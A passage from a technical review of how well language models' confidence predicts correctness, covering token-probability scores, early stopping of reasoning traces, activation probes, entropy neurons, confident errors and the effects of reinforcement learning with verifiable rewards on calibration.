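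ECE probably rises mainly because problems with long solutions are harder, rather than because calibration worsens. Zhao calculated confidence by adding 1.5 to the average log-probability of a step and passing the result through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the first step, this put all 300 problems between 0.802 and 0.818. With confidence almost constant, ECE is close to 0.81 minus the model's accuracy. Accuracy was 63%, which gives about 0.18, and ECE was still 0.186 at the second step, which all 300 problems had. Only long solutions have an eighth step, so by then 25 or 42 problems remained (the paper gives both numbers). If confidence was still about 0.81, an ECE of 0.312 means that the model got about half of them right.

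Zhao's main result concerns uncertainty about the final answer. After each reasoning step, the model wrote five short completions, and Zhao computed the entropy of the answers they reached. This measures how much the answers agree and doesn't use token probabilities. Zhao counted a trace as monotone if the entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

In the 300-problem sample, 69% of monotone traces and 47% of the others ended in the right answer. The difference appeared again with Mistral-7B (72% against 38%), on the full GSM8K test set (93% against 82%) and on MATH-500 (64% against 30%). The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. Entropy can fall quickly in a trace that ends in a wrong answer, while a rise partway through may mean that a new step conflicts with an earlier one.

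The size of the effect is uncertain. Three runs of 300 GSM8K problems with different random seeds gave differences of 5 to 14 points, compared with 22 in the original sample. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also got 63% right in the original sample but about 90% on the full test set. That gap is too large to be chance, so some part of the set-up must have changed, such as how the software extracted answers.

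Length and difficulty could also explain the pattern's link to correctness, since entropy has more chances to rise in a trace with more steps. To check both, Zhao adjusted for the number of steps, the length of the question and the agreement between three full traces in the original sample. The monotone pattern still predicted correctness, and the odds of a right answer were 2.4 times as high for monotone traces. Zhao did not make this adjustment for MATH-500, where the difference was largest and problems vary more in difficulty.

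Simpler methods did about as well as the monotone pattern. When a system answered only the 73.7% of problems it was most confident about, choosing them by the monotone pattern gave 68.8% accuracy and used about 1,500 tokens per problem. Choosing them by agreement among three full traces gave 70.6% accuracy and used 831 tokens. Ranking traces by number of steps, shortest first, was slightly less accurate at that cut-off but equally good on average over all cut-offs.

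### Longer reasoning budgets

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that longer reasoning can make a model overconfident. In their account, the first few tokens commit the model to a hypothesis, and each later token is more likely to support it than to challenge it, so confidence grows while the chance of being right stays the same. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that extended reasoning similarly amplified confidence in wrong intermediate hypotheses. The idea also fits the theory above, in which the grounds for expecting calibration no longer hold once a model reasons.

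Hiremath and Hiremath's own data show the greatest overconfidence when the model doesn't reason at all, rather than overconfidence that grows with the reasoning budget. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions under four instructions, from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. They then asked the model how confident it was, so the results concern stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 percentage points with no reasoning and by 25 with the most.

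The reported ECE values were 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 from the shortest budget to the longest. These can't be correct if they were computed from the same answers as average confidence and accuracy, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between those two, which was at least 0.245 at every budget. Only 42% of the responses contained both a readable answer and a readable confidence value, and an unsure model may be less likely to give a confidence value. The study therefore doesn't show whether longer reasoning makes either stated or generation confidence less reliable.

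### The shape of the confidence curve

DeepConf uses a fixed rule to reduce a trace's confidence to a number. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) instead trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace is correct from its sequence of token confidences. Its only input is up to the last 2,048 values of $C_i$, without the question or the text of the trace. They used 1,200 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, with 128 traces per question from the same 1.5B model that Mallappa tested.

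NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than tail confidence at every input length on all three sets. Among 64-token windows, those near the end of the trace generally separated right from wrong traces better than earlier ones. On ReClor, a set of logic questions with closely competing options, both scores were only modestly better than chance with the 1.5B model, but NeuralConf did much better with a 7B model.

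Training and test questions were separate, so NeuralConf could not succeed by memorising questions. It could still learn what confidence curves look like on hard questions, which could raise its AUROC because the values pool traces from different questions. Liu and colleagues don't report AUROC within questions, which would show whether the network detects more than question difficulty.

The study controls only partly for trace length. Traces with fewer than 2,048 tokens need padding, and although padded positions are excluded from the final average, the network may still detect where a short trace begins. In an analysis limited to traces with at least 2,048 tokens, right and wrong traces still formed more distinct groups in the trained network than in the raw data. The 64-token windows also give every trace the same amount of input. Neither check rules out that confidence near the end of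 a trace could differ between long and short traces. A comparison with trace length alone would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

Voting compares only traces on the same question, so it gives some evidence about those traces. The table shows percentage accuracy on 300 test questions per set.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
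| Top 10% by tail confidence | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Top 90% by tail confidence | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Votes weighted by NeuralConf | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

NeuralConf's advantage over a majority vote was equivalent to one or two more correct answers per 300 questions. The majority was already right on most questions, so even a useful score might have had little room to improve accuracy. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence reduced accuracy on all three sets, including by 7 points on MMLU. Liu and colleagues suggest that the 13 remaining traces were too few. That may explain part of the loss, but the small model's confidence may also have been a poor guide to correctness on these questions.

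*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also finds that how uncertainty changes over a trace predicts correctness on mathematics and logic tasks. On GSM8K, average uncertainty in Qwen 2.5's traces fell similarly whether the answer was right or wrong, and the two averages clearly differed only in some sections of the trace. Rising confidence is therefore normal as a trace nears its end, even when the answer is wrong.

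### Stopping a trace early

Early stopping is a harder test of confidence than filtering, because the decision to stop a trace comes before it has an answer. Mallappa simulated early stopping on finished traces. Four traces per problem ran to the end and set a baseline, and a detector could stop any of the other 12 after its first 128 tokens. The detectors included DeepConf's sliding window and CUSUM, a standard statistical method that adds up evidence of a lasting drop in confidence. Mallappa compared them with drawing fewer traces and ignoring confidence.

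On MATH500, drawing fewer traces was more accurate than using the detectors at every level of compute. With half the full compute, drawing fewer traces got 90.0% of problems right, and the best detector got 88.4%. On GSM8K, these methods were within 0.6 points of each other when using between 40% and 70% of the full compute. Cutting every trace off at a fixed length did far worse on both sets, because many long traces would have reached the right answer. The limits of the length audit apply here too, because it used the same small model and problems.

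Fu and colleagues' larger models did better with early stopping. In the low setting, stopping weak traces without the agreement rule saved 54% to 57% of DeepSeek-8B's tokens on the four competitions, and accuracy on each was at least as high as with a 512-trace majority vote. On AIME25, for example, it was 86.4%, compared with 82.3% for the majority vote. But their comparison doesn't show how accurate a majority vote would have been with the same number of tokens.

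A drop in confidence is a poor reason to stop reasoning, perhaps because progress often comes suddenly. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces off at successive points, asked the model to answer immediately, and measured the probability it gave to the correct answer. This probability often jumped instead of rising gradually. A trace may therefore look unpromising until shortly before the model finds the solution. The measurement requires knowing the correct answer, so a system can't use it to decide when to stop.

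Hwang and colleagues also measured how likely models were to begin a new paragraph with particular words. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of "Wait" was 26% in traces with wrong answers and 15% in traces with right ones. The comparison doesn't control for problem difficulty, and harder problems probably cause more hesitation. The word appeared before the jump, when the model was reconsidering its approach, and after it, when the model was rechecking an answer it had already found. A rule that stops a trace at such a dip in confidence could cut off a correction or a harmless check.

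A model can also stop sampling once enough traces agree, which limits the number of traces instead of their length. In a simulation on Zhao's 300 GSM8K problems, this method averaged 2.35 traces and 674 tokens per problem and got 66.3% right, while a vote among five traces averaged 1,386 tokens and got 65.3% right.

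## Evidence from the model's internal activations

Before a language model writes its first token, its layers process the whole question and produce thousands of numbers, called activations. The last step converts these into one probability for each token in the vocabulary, and this step could lose information about whether the model will answer correctly. Researchers use probes to look for that information in the activations, which also lets them estimate the model's success before it has written anything.

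### How researchers train a probe

A language model keeps a vector for each token of its input, and every layer adds to it. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded this vector at the last token of each question, let the model answer at temperature 0, and marked the answer right or wrong. They then built the probe in three steps:

1. Average the vectors from questions the model got right ($\mu_+$) and from those it got wrong ($\mu_-$).
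2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, $w=\mu_+-\mu_-$.
3. Score a new question by how far its vector $h$ lies along that direction, starting from the midpoint of the two averages, $\mu$.

$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1), so a question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for right and wrong answers.

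AUROC is the natural measure because the result is not a probability. Each layer has its own vectors, and the researchers used 10,000 trivia questions to find the best layer for each model. Early layers predicted success poorly, and predictions stopped improving much around the middle of the network.

Lugoloobi and colleagues instead used regression, which fits the weights that best predict the labels. They took activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's turn. Both kinds of probe need only one pass through the question.

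### From trivia to other subjects

Moreno Cencerrado's team tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. They compared the probes with the model's stated confidence that it would answer correctly, and with a predictor trained on the same right-or-wrong labels. That predictor's only input was a numerical summary of the question's text, made by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

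| Test set | Probe | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, so a question's wording alone predicts much of a model's success there. But the predictor carried over poorly to other subjects, perhaps because it had learned which trivia topics each model was weak in. The probe carried over much better, with a few exceptions. On simple arithmetic, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

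Individual cases also suggest that the probe's score tracks something like confidence. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" usually had very low scores. Some wrong answers with high scores were close, such as Mistral 7B giving 1892 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, so the probe may partly detect how famous a person is.

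No trivia-trained probe predicted success on GSM8K well, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.60. The models got only 11% to 44% of these problems right, because the prompts did not ask them to reason. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did better, with a reported accuracy of 65% to 67%, compared with about 50% for the trivia-trained probes. So the activations held some information about success on these problems, but in a different direction from the one found with trivia. The trivia-trained probes did work on simple sums, which shows that they can work on numerical questions. They may fail on GSM8K because its problems need several steps, whereas a model can answer trivia questions and simple sums in one.

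### Mathematics, coding and human difficulty

Lugoloobi's team trained probes on mathematics problems to predict whether a majority vote over five attempts would be right. On MATH, the probes' AUROC was about 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and for GPT-OSS-20B at all three levels of reasoning effort, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for a predictor based only on the words in the problem. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, probes for six models and settings predicted whether at least one of five attempts would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.91. Word-based predictors reached 0.64 to 0.86, so using the activations improved prediction only modestly.

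Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems transferred only partly to another. Probes trained on MATH had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for six of seven models and settings, but 0.52 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. GPT-OSS-20B's probes trained on GSM8K reached only 0.54 to 0.66 on MATH.

The same activations also predict how hard people find a problem. The researchers used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, with difficulty estimated from students' results. Probes trained to predict human difficulty had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with these estimates, while probes trained to predict the model's own solve rate had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64 with that rate. Noise in the measured solve rates explains part of this difference for GPT-OSS-20B, but the correlation was still only 0.64 for the Qwen models, whose solve rates were measured over 50 attempts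 per problem.

How hard a problem is for humans is nevertheless different from how likely the model is to solve it. At every level of reasoning effort, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty estimates did, so the probe detects more than how hard students find a problem.

As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, the average AUROC for predicting its success on mathematics from its activations fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi's team concluded that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict this way. However, the average weights three test sets equally, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems.

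| Test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average of these three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| School competition problems | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

At high effort, the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUROC on AIME depends entirely on how the probe ranked the two failures. Without AIME, the average AUROC falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The school competition gives better evidence of a decline because its test set has 2,975 problems. A small neural network used as a probe averaged 0.76 at high effort and appeared to recover most of the loss, but this improvement also came from the AIME problems. On GSM8K, the network did worse than the linear probe.

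A real decline is plausible because a long trace contains many steps that the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its activations, and any of them could decide the outcome. Solve rates also become harder to rank as the model improves. At high effort it solved 84% of the school competition problems, so most of them probably had solve rates near 1.

GPT-OSS-20B also wrote more on problems that people find hard, including many that it could solve easily. Lugoloobi's team interpret this as a sign that length tracks human difficulty rather than the model's chance of failure. But in the same data, the model also succeeded less often when its outputs were longer.

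### Choosing a model before it answers

To choose which model should attempt a problem, Lugoloobi's team trained a separate probe for each of five options and sent each problem to the option with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i(x)-\lambda\,\hat c_i$$

where $\hat p_i(x)$ is the estimated chance of success, $\hat c_i$ is the option's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Suppose high effort has a 95% chance of success and a cost of 1, while medium effort has a 90% chance and a cost of 0.25. With $\lambda=0.2$ the values are 0.75 and 0.85, so the system chooses medium effort. With $\lambda=0$ it ignores cost and chooses high effort.

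The table shows results for the MATH test set, with costs based on commercial prices for generated tokens.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7 | 3.28 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6 | 4.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4 | 11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0 | 40.00 |
| Probes, $\lambda=0.2$ | 91.7 | 10.35 |
| Probes, $\lambda=0$ | 93.0 | 28.37 |
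| Perfect knowledge of success | 95.7 | 6.37 |

Routing reportedly matched the accuracy of high effort at about 70% lower cost. Most of that saving doesn't require a probe, since always using medium effort costs 71% less than high effort and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. Compared with medium effort, the probes gained 0.3 points and saved another 12%. The clearest gain came when routing ignored cost and was more accurate than any single option, because the models fail on different problems.

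On AIME 2025, routing matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort and cost about a third less, but the set has only 30 problems and the researchers tried many values of $\lambda$ on it. On GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as routing and slightly cheaper. Routing by answer agreement cost far more because every model had to generate its answers first. On MATH, it reached 92.4% accuracy for $77.88.

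### Topic, question type and other models' activations

A probe can predict success without detecting anything about the model's own state. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) illustrates this with questions about people's fields of work. If a model usually fails on these, a probe can learn to recognise the topic and predict failure every time, including on a question about Abraham Lincoln, even if the model could answer it correctly. A probe can also learn to recognise questions with two options and predict success, because a model will often guess the answer correctly.

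Both probe studies controlled for part of this by using some form of both text-only predictors and tests on new subjects. These controls can't rule out that the activations just represent the question better than the text-only predictor does. A stricter control is to predict one model's success from another model's activations, which represent the same question but contain nothing about the first model's state.

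*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On complete test sets, probes on another model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own activations for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) similarly reports that Qwen and Llama models, given only the question, predicted each other's success about as well as their own.

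One possible reason is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The three models in Ashuach's study had matching outcomes on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so signs of one model's success usually predicted another's. The researchers therefore tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations then had a consistent advantage of about 5% over the other model's on factual questions, but no advantage in mathematics.

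The factual advantage grew through the layers, which the researchers think reflects the model retrieving facts from memory. The 5% figure probably overstates what a model's own activations add on ordinary questions, because limiting the test to disagreements puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Suppose Qwen gets a question right and Llama gets it wrong. A probe on Llama's activations that detects Llama's coming failure will tend to predict failure for Qwen too, because the two models usually agree.

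These results limit the claim that probes on mathematics measure difficulty specific to one model. Lugoloobi's probes predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty estimates did, but the study did not test whether another model's activations would predict them equally well. Such probes may succeed by detecting features that make a problem hard for many language models.

### Comparison with generation confidence

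Neither pre-generation study compared its probes with token probabilities, so they don't show whether activations hold information that the output lacks. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using 500 TriviaQA questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared each answer's length-normalised probability with the best probe on activations from any of the first five positions, starting just before the answer.

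Generation confidence outperformed the probes for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the best probe and 0.63 for the probe that ran before the answer. For Pythia-6.9B, the difference was 0.10 according to the results table but 0.157 according to the text. The probes did slightly better only for the two smallest models.

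The small number of questions may have limited the probes' performance. Moreno Cencerrado's probe for Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on tens of thousands of trivia questions, reached 0.76 before the model wrote anything. Generation confidence scored about the same in Roy's test, although the two studies used different questions and prompts. The main advantage of a probe here is an earlier estimate rather than a more accurate one.

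A probe may also detect how concentrated the model's answers will be, which the output probabilities already show. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained models together with probes to predict the probability that the model would give to the right option. On medical topics outside the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated 0.94 with the concentration of its answers and 0.81 with the probability of the right option. It therefore gave high estimates for many questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option.

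Activations during reasoning may provide further evidence. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) trained probes on individual attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Probes on the best heads distinguished true from false reasoning steps with up to 85% accuracy. The probes had access to the text of each step, so they were checking written work rather than forecasting whether the model could solve the problem.

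### Changing confidence without changing the answer

A model's output confidence can change while its preferred answer stays the same. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a few neurons in the last layer, which they call entropy neurons, are one cause of this.

Just before computing the logits, many models normalise the final vector, which involves dividing it by a measure of its size. The matrix that turns this vector into logits gives almost no weight to some directions, about a dozen of the 768 in GPT-2 Small. An entropy neuron writes a large value in these directions. This makes the vector larger, so normalisation shrinks its components in the other directions, and the logits move closer together, much as they do when the temperature is raised.

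Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron halves the logits, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the model's confidence in its first choice has dropped by 0.20.

To test this mechanism, the researchers fixed single neurons at their average activation and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the test with the size of the normalisation held constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

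The neurons limit the loss from confident mistakes. In GPT-2 Small, one of them slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. It was especially active in repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict, and limiting its activation on such text reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Stolfo's team also found neurons that change confidence by moving the model's output towards or away from how often each token occurs overall.

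Later work confirms that entropy neurons affect confidence, but they don't fully explain why it differs between models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three of these neurons from GPT-2 Medium reduced entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. Versions of the model without normalisation were overconfident, but only partly because these neurons no longer had their effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models, with similar weights, and concluded that they can't explain why the two differ in confidence. The comparison doesn't show whether post-training changes how strongly the neurons activate.

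These experiments concern single tokens in ordinary text, not success at solving problems. But they show that a model's confidence can rise or fall while its ability to find the right answer stays the same.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Low confidence may not be enough to detect a model's errors, because not all errors come from missing knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer correctly when prompted differently. They tested seven base and post-trained models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions.

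They counted an answer as known if the model gave it in all six of its responses, one made by picking the top token at each step and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. This is a fairly strict test, though a model that was right 90% of the time on each independent attempt would still pass it about half the time. They then put the same question in different contexts. One was a request for help with a school project, written in a childlike tone. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, with Alice as the smarter of the two and Bob answering.

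For answers that were now wrong, the researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the difference in probability between the top two tokens, and the spread of sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. They chose the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a set with equal numbers of each.

Between 10% and 40% of these errors on known questions were above the threshold. For Mistral-7B in the childlike context, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. For the post-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so.

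Any imperfect score will put some errors above the threshold, but confident errors tended to occur on the same questions in both contexts. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error in either context had one in both, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The contexts may explain some of these errors. A model trained to predict text could assign high probability to a wrong answer because a weaker student such as Bob would plausibly write it. This explanation fits the childlike request less well, because there the model is asked to help.

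A threshold on generation confidence would accept all of these errors, and lowering the model's confidence in every answer would cause correct answers to be rejected too. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies errors by both knowledge and certainty, because errors caused by missing knowledge may need a different remedy from errors the model makes when it has the knowledge.

### What a probe can decode and what the model uses

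A probe shows that activations contain information, but the model may not use that information when it answers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as the difference between availability and causal use. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

Roy's team added each direction their probes had found to the activations just before the answer, at one layer and with six different strengths, and counted how many wrong answers became right. None did in any of the seven models. Changing several layers or positions might have worked. A direction that separates success from failure also needn't contain the missing answer. If a model has never learned the capital of a country, moving its activations towards "likely to succeed" can't supply the name.

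A model's activations sometimes seem to contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained to identify the correct option were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers. However, the probes learned from labelled questions in each dataset, so some of their advantage may come from patterns in the data that the model had no chance to learn. In a medical setting, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that interventions on activations could not correct errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect.

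Whether a model answers a question seems to depend partly on internal information about what it has learned. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues cite experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions in the activations that distinguish familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones. Changing the activations of a chat model along these directions could make it refuse a question or invent an answer.

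## Training experiments and their effect on confidence

Training experiments measure the same model before and after a change, so they give better evidence of what alters its confidence than the studies above, most of which measure finished models. Many of these experiments study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual way to train reasoning models. In RLVR, the model attempts each problem several times, an automatic check marks the final answers, and training makes the successful responses more probable. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model was confident or guessing.

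### How a reward for right answers moves probability

Suppose a model can give three responses to a problem. A and B are correct and have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. C is wrong and has a probability of 0.4. RLVR maximises the expected reward

$$J=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

where $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. This is the solve rate, here 0.6. Moving all of C's probability to A and B raises it to 1, and the model then spreads its probability over two responses instead of three. If A and B keep their ratio of 2 to 1, entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.64.

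Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, go further and incorrectly state that any optimum puts all the probability on a single correct response. In the example, splitting the probability evenly between A and B earns an expected reward of 1, the same as putting it all on A. Their proof uses the fact that a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner of the set of distributions, where one response has all the probability. But such an objective can have other optima too, and they acknowledge in their appendix that any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward.

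Expecting collapse onto one response therefore requires a reason why training would end at a corner. The way training updates the model may provide one. If each response had its own logit $\theta_i$ and training followed the exact gradient, the logits would change at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=p_i\,(R_i-J)$$

A's logit would start rising at a rate of 0.16 and B's at 0.08, so A's lead would grow. By the time the solve rate reached 99%, A would have a probability of 0.88 and B 0.11, a ratio of 8 to 1. If A and B had started equal, they would have stayed equal. A different update rule, the natural gradient, would have kept their initial ratio of 2 to 1.

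Real training also learns from small samples. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each problem, often eight, and gives each one the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A correct response with a probability of 5% is missing from 66% of such groups, and then gets no direct credit. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite work by He and colleagues that found a tendency in GRPO to reinforce responses that were already probable. An extra reward for unlikely correct responses counteracted it.

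A penalty for departing from the original model would also work against collapse. The usual form of this penalty has a single best distribution, which in the example keeps A and B at 2 to 1. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained without the penalty, as did the three other teams whose calibration methods appear below.

Another option is to reward several answers at once. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list several different answers in one response and rewarded it for each correct one. On a set of programming tasks, the first program listed was right 49% of the time, compared with 29% for a model trained in the ordinary way. On a set of medical diagnoses, the first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model.

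If a model has learned to solve a problem every time, a confidence of 1 is accurate. The model becomes overconfident when its high confidence spreads to problems it fails. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that this will happen because a network's logits change continuously with its input, so a prompt close to a training problem gets a similarly concentrated probability distribution even if its correct answer is different. This is plausible, but continuity alone doesn't determine how close the prompt has to be.

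GRPO also provides no direct signal to lower a model's high confidence on training problems it keeps failing. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the problem causes no update.

### A training run on Qwen3-8B

Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with its long reasoning mode switched off. They report that average confidence on AIME24 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. An overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

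The study uses both token probabilities and stated confidence, and it is unclear from the text which of the two these figures describe. The main results, shown in the table as averages over five sets of mathematics problems, help to settle this.

| Confidence measure | Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
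| Token probabilities | After | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

After RLVR, the error based on token probabilities rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across all five sets, and from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME24. The same error based on stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363 on average, so the evidence that RLVR increased overconfidence in this model concerns only generation confidence.

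Even for generation confidence the evidence is mixed, because ECE fell as the model became more accurate. The reported overconfidence error is also inconsistent with the paper's definition, which makes it one part of ECE and so no larger than ECE. After training, it was 0.362 and ECE was 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over the overconfident bins alone, in which case the rise in overconfidence error could mean a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on a smaller share of the answers.

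The source of the average confidence is less clear. The paper names sequence probability as its token-based measure, but a 1,000-token response with a sequence probability of 0.88 would need an average token probability of 0.9999. A length-normalised score is more likely. But neither measure fits the AIME24 results. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. With an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5%, it would have to be at least 0.555, but the reported value for token probabilities is 0.370. For stated confidence, it would have to be at least 0.58, but the reported value is 0.515. The figures of 0.88 and 0.98 therefore can't come from the responses behind the main results, so they are weak evidence of how far token confidence rose.

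### Ranking after RLVR

After training, token probabilities still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.749. A model can become more overconfident without losing this ranking. For example, if training raised confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 on right answers and from 0.80 to 0.97 on wrong ones, the ranking would be unchanged. Benchmark studies by Plaut and colleagues and by Zenn and Geiping also found that post-trained models' probabilities remained informative about correctness.

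The choice of tokens included in the confidence score affects whether it still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones after training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR and averaged the probabilities of only its final-answer tokens. One of their training sets was a version of HotpotQA, in which the model answers a question from several paragraphs. They had removed paragraphs needed to answer many of the questions. Answer-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 on this dataset, higher than any other confidence measure they tested. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

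ECE was 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on mathematics, almost equal to the error rate in both cases, so confidence must have been near 1 on almost every answer. As in the benchmark study by Ma, Schell and colleagues, the answer was usually determined before the model wrote it out. Scores computed over the whole response are less affected by this, which may be why Ma, Wen and colleagues found that confidence ranked answers much better on mathematics. Damani and colleagues don't report how well the base model's answer-token probabilities ranked its answers, so their results don't show whether RLVR made the ranking worse.

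### More attempts and fewer abstentions

A reward that depends only on correctness also encourages guessing. A guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model trained on this reward should abstain less, and two studies found that reasoning models do.

Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions. In the table, accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) cover only questions that all models of a given size attempted. ECE is calculated from the models' stated confidence. The number of questions differs between model families.

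| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| The same size, trained on reasoning traces | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| The same size, with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
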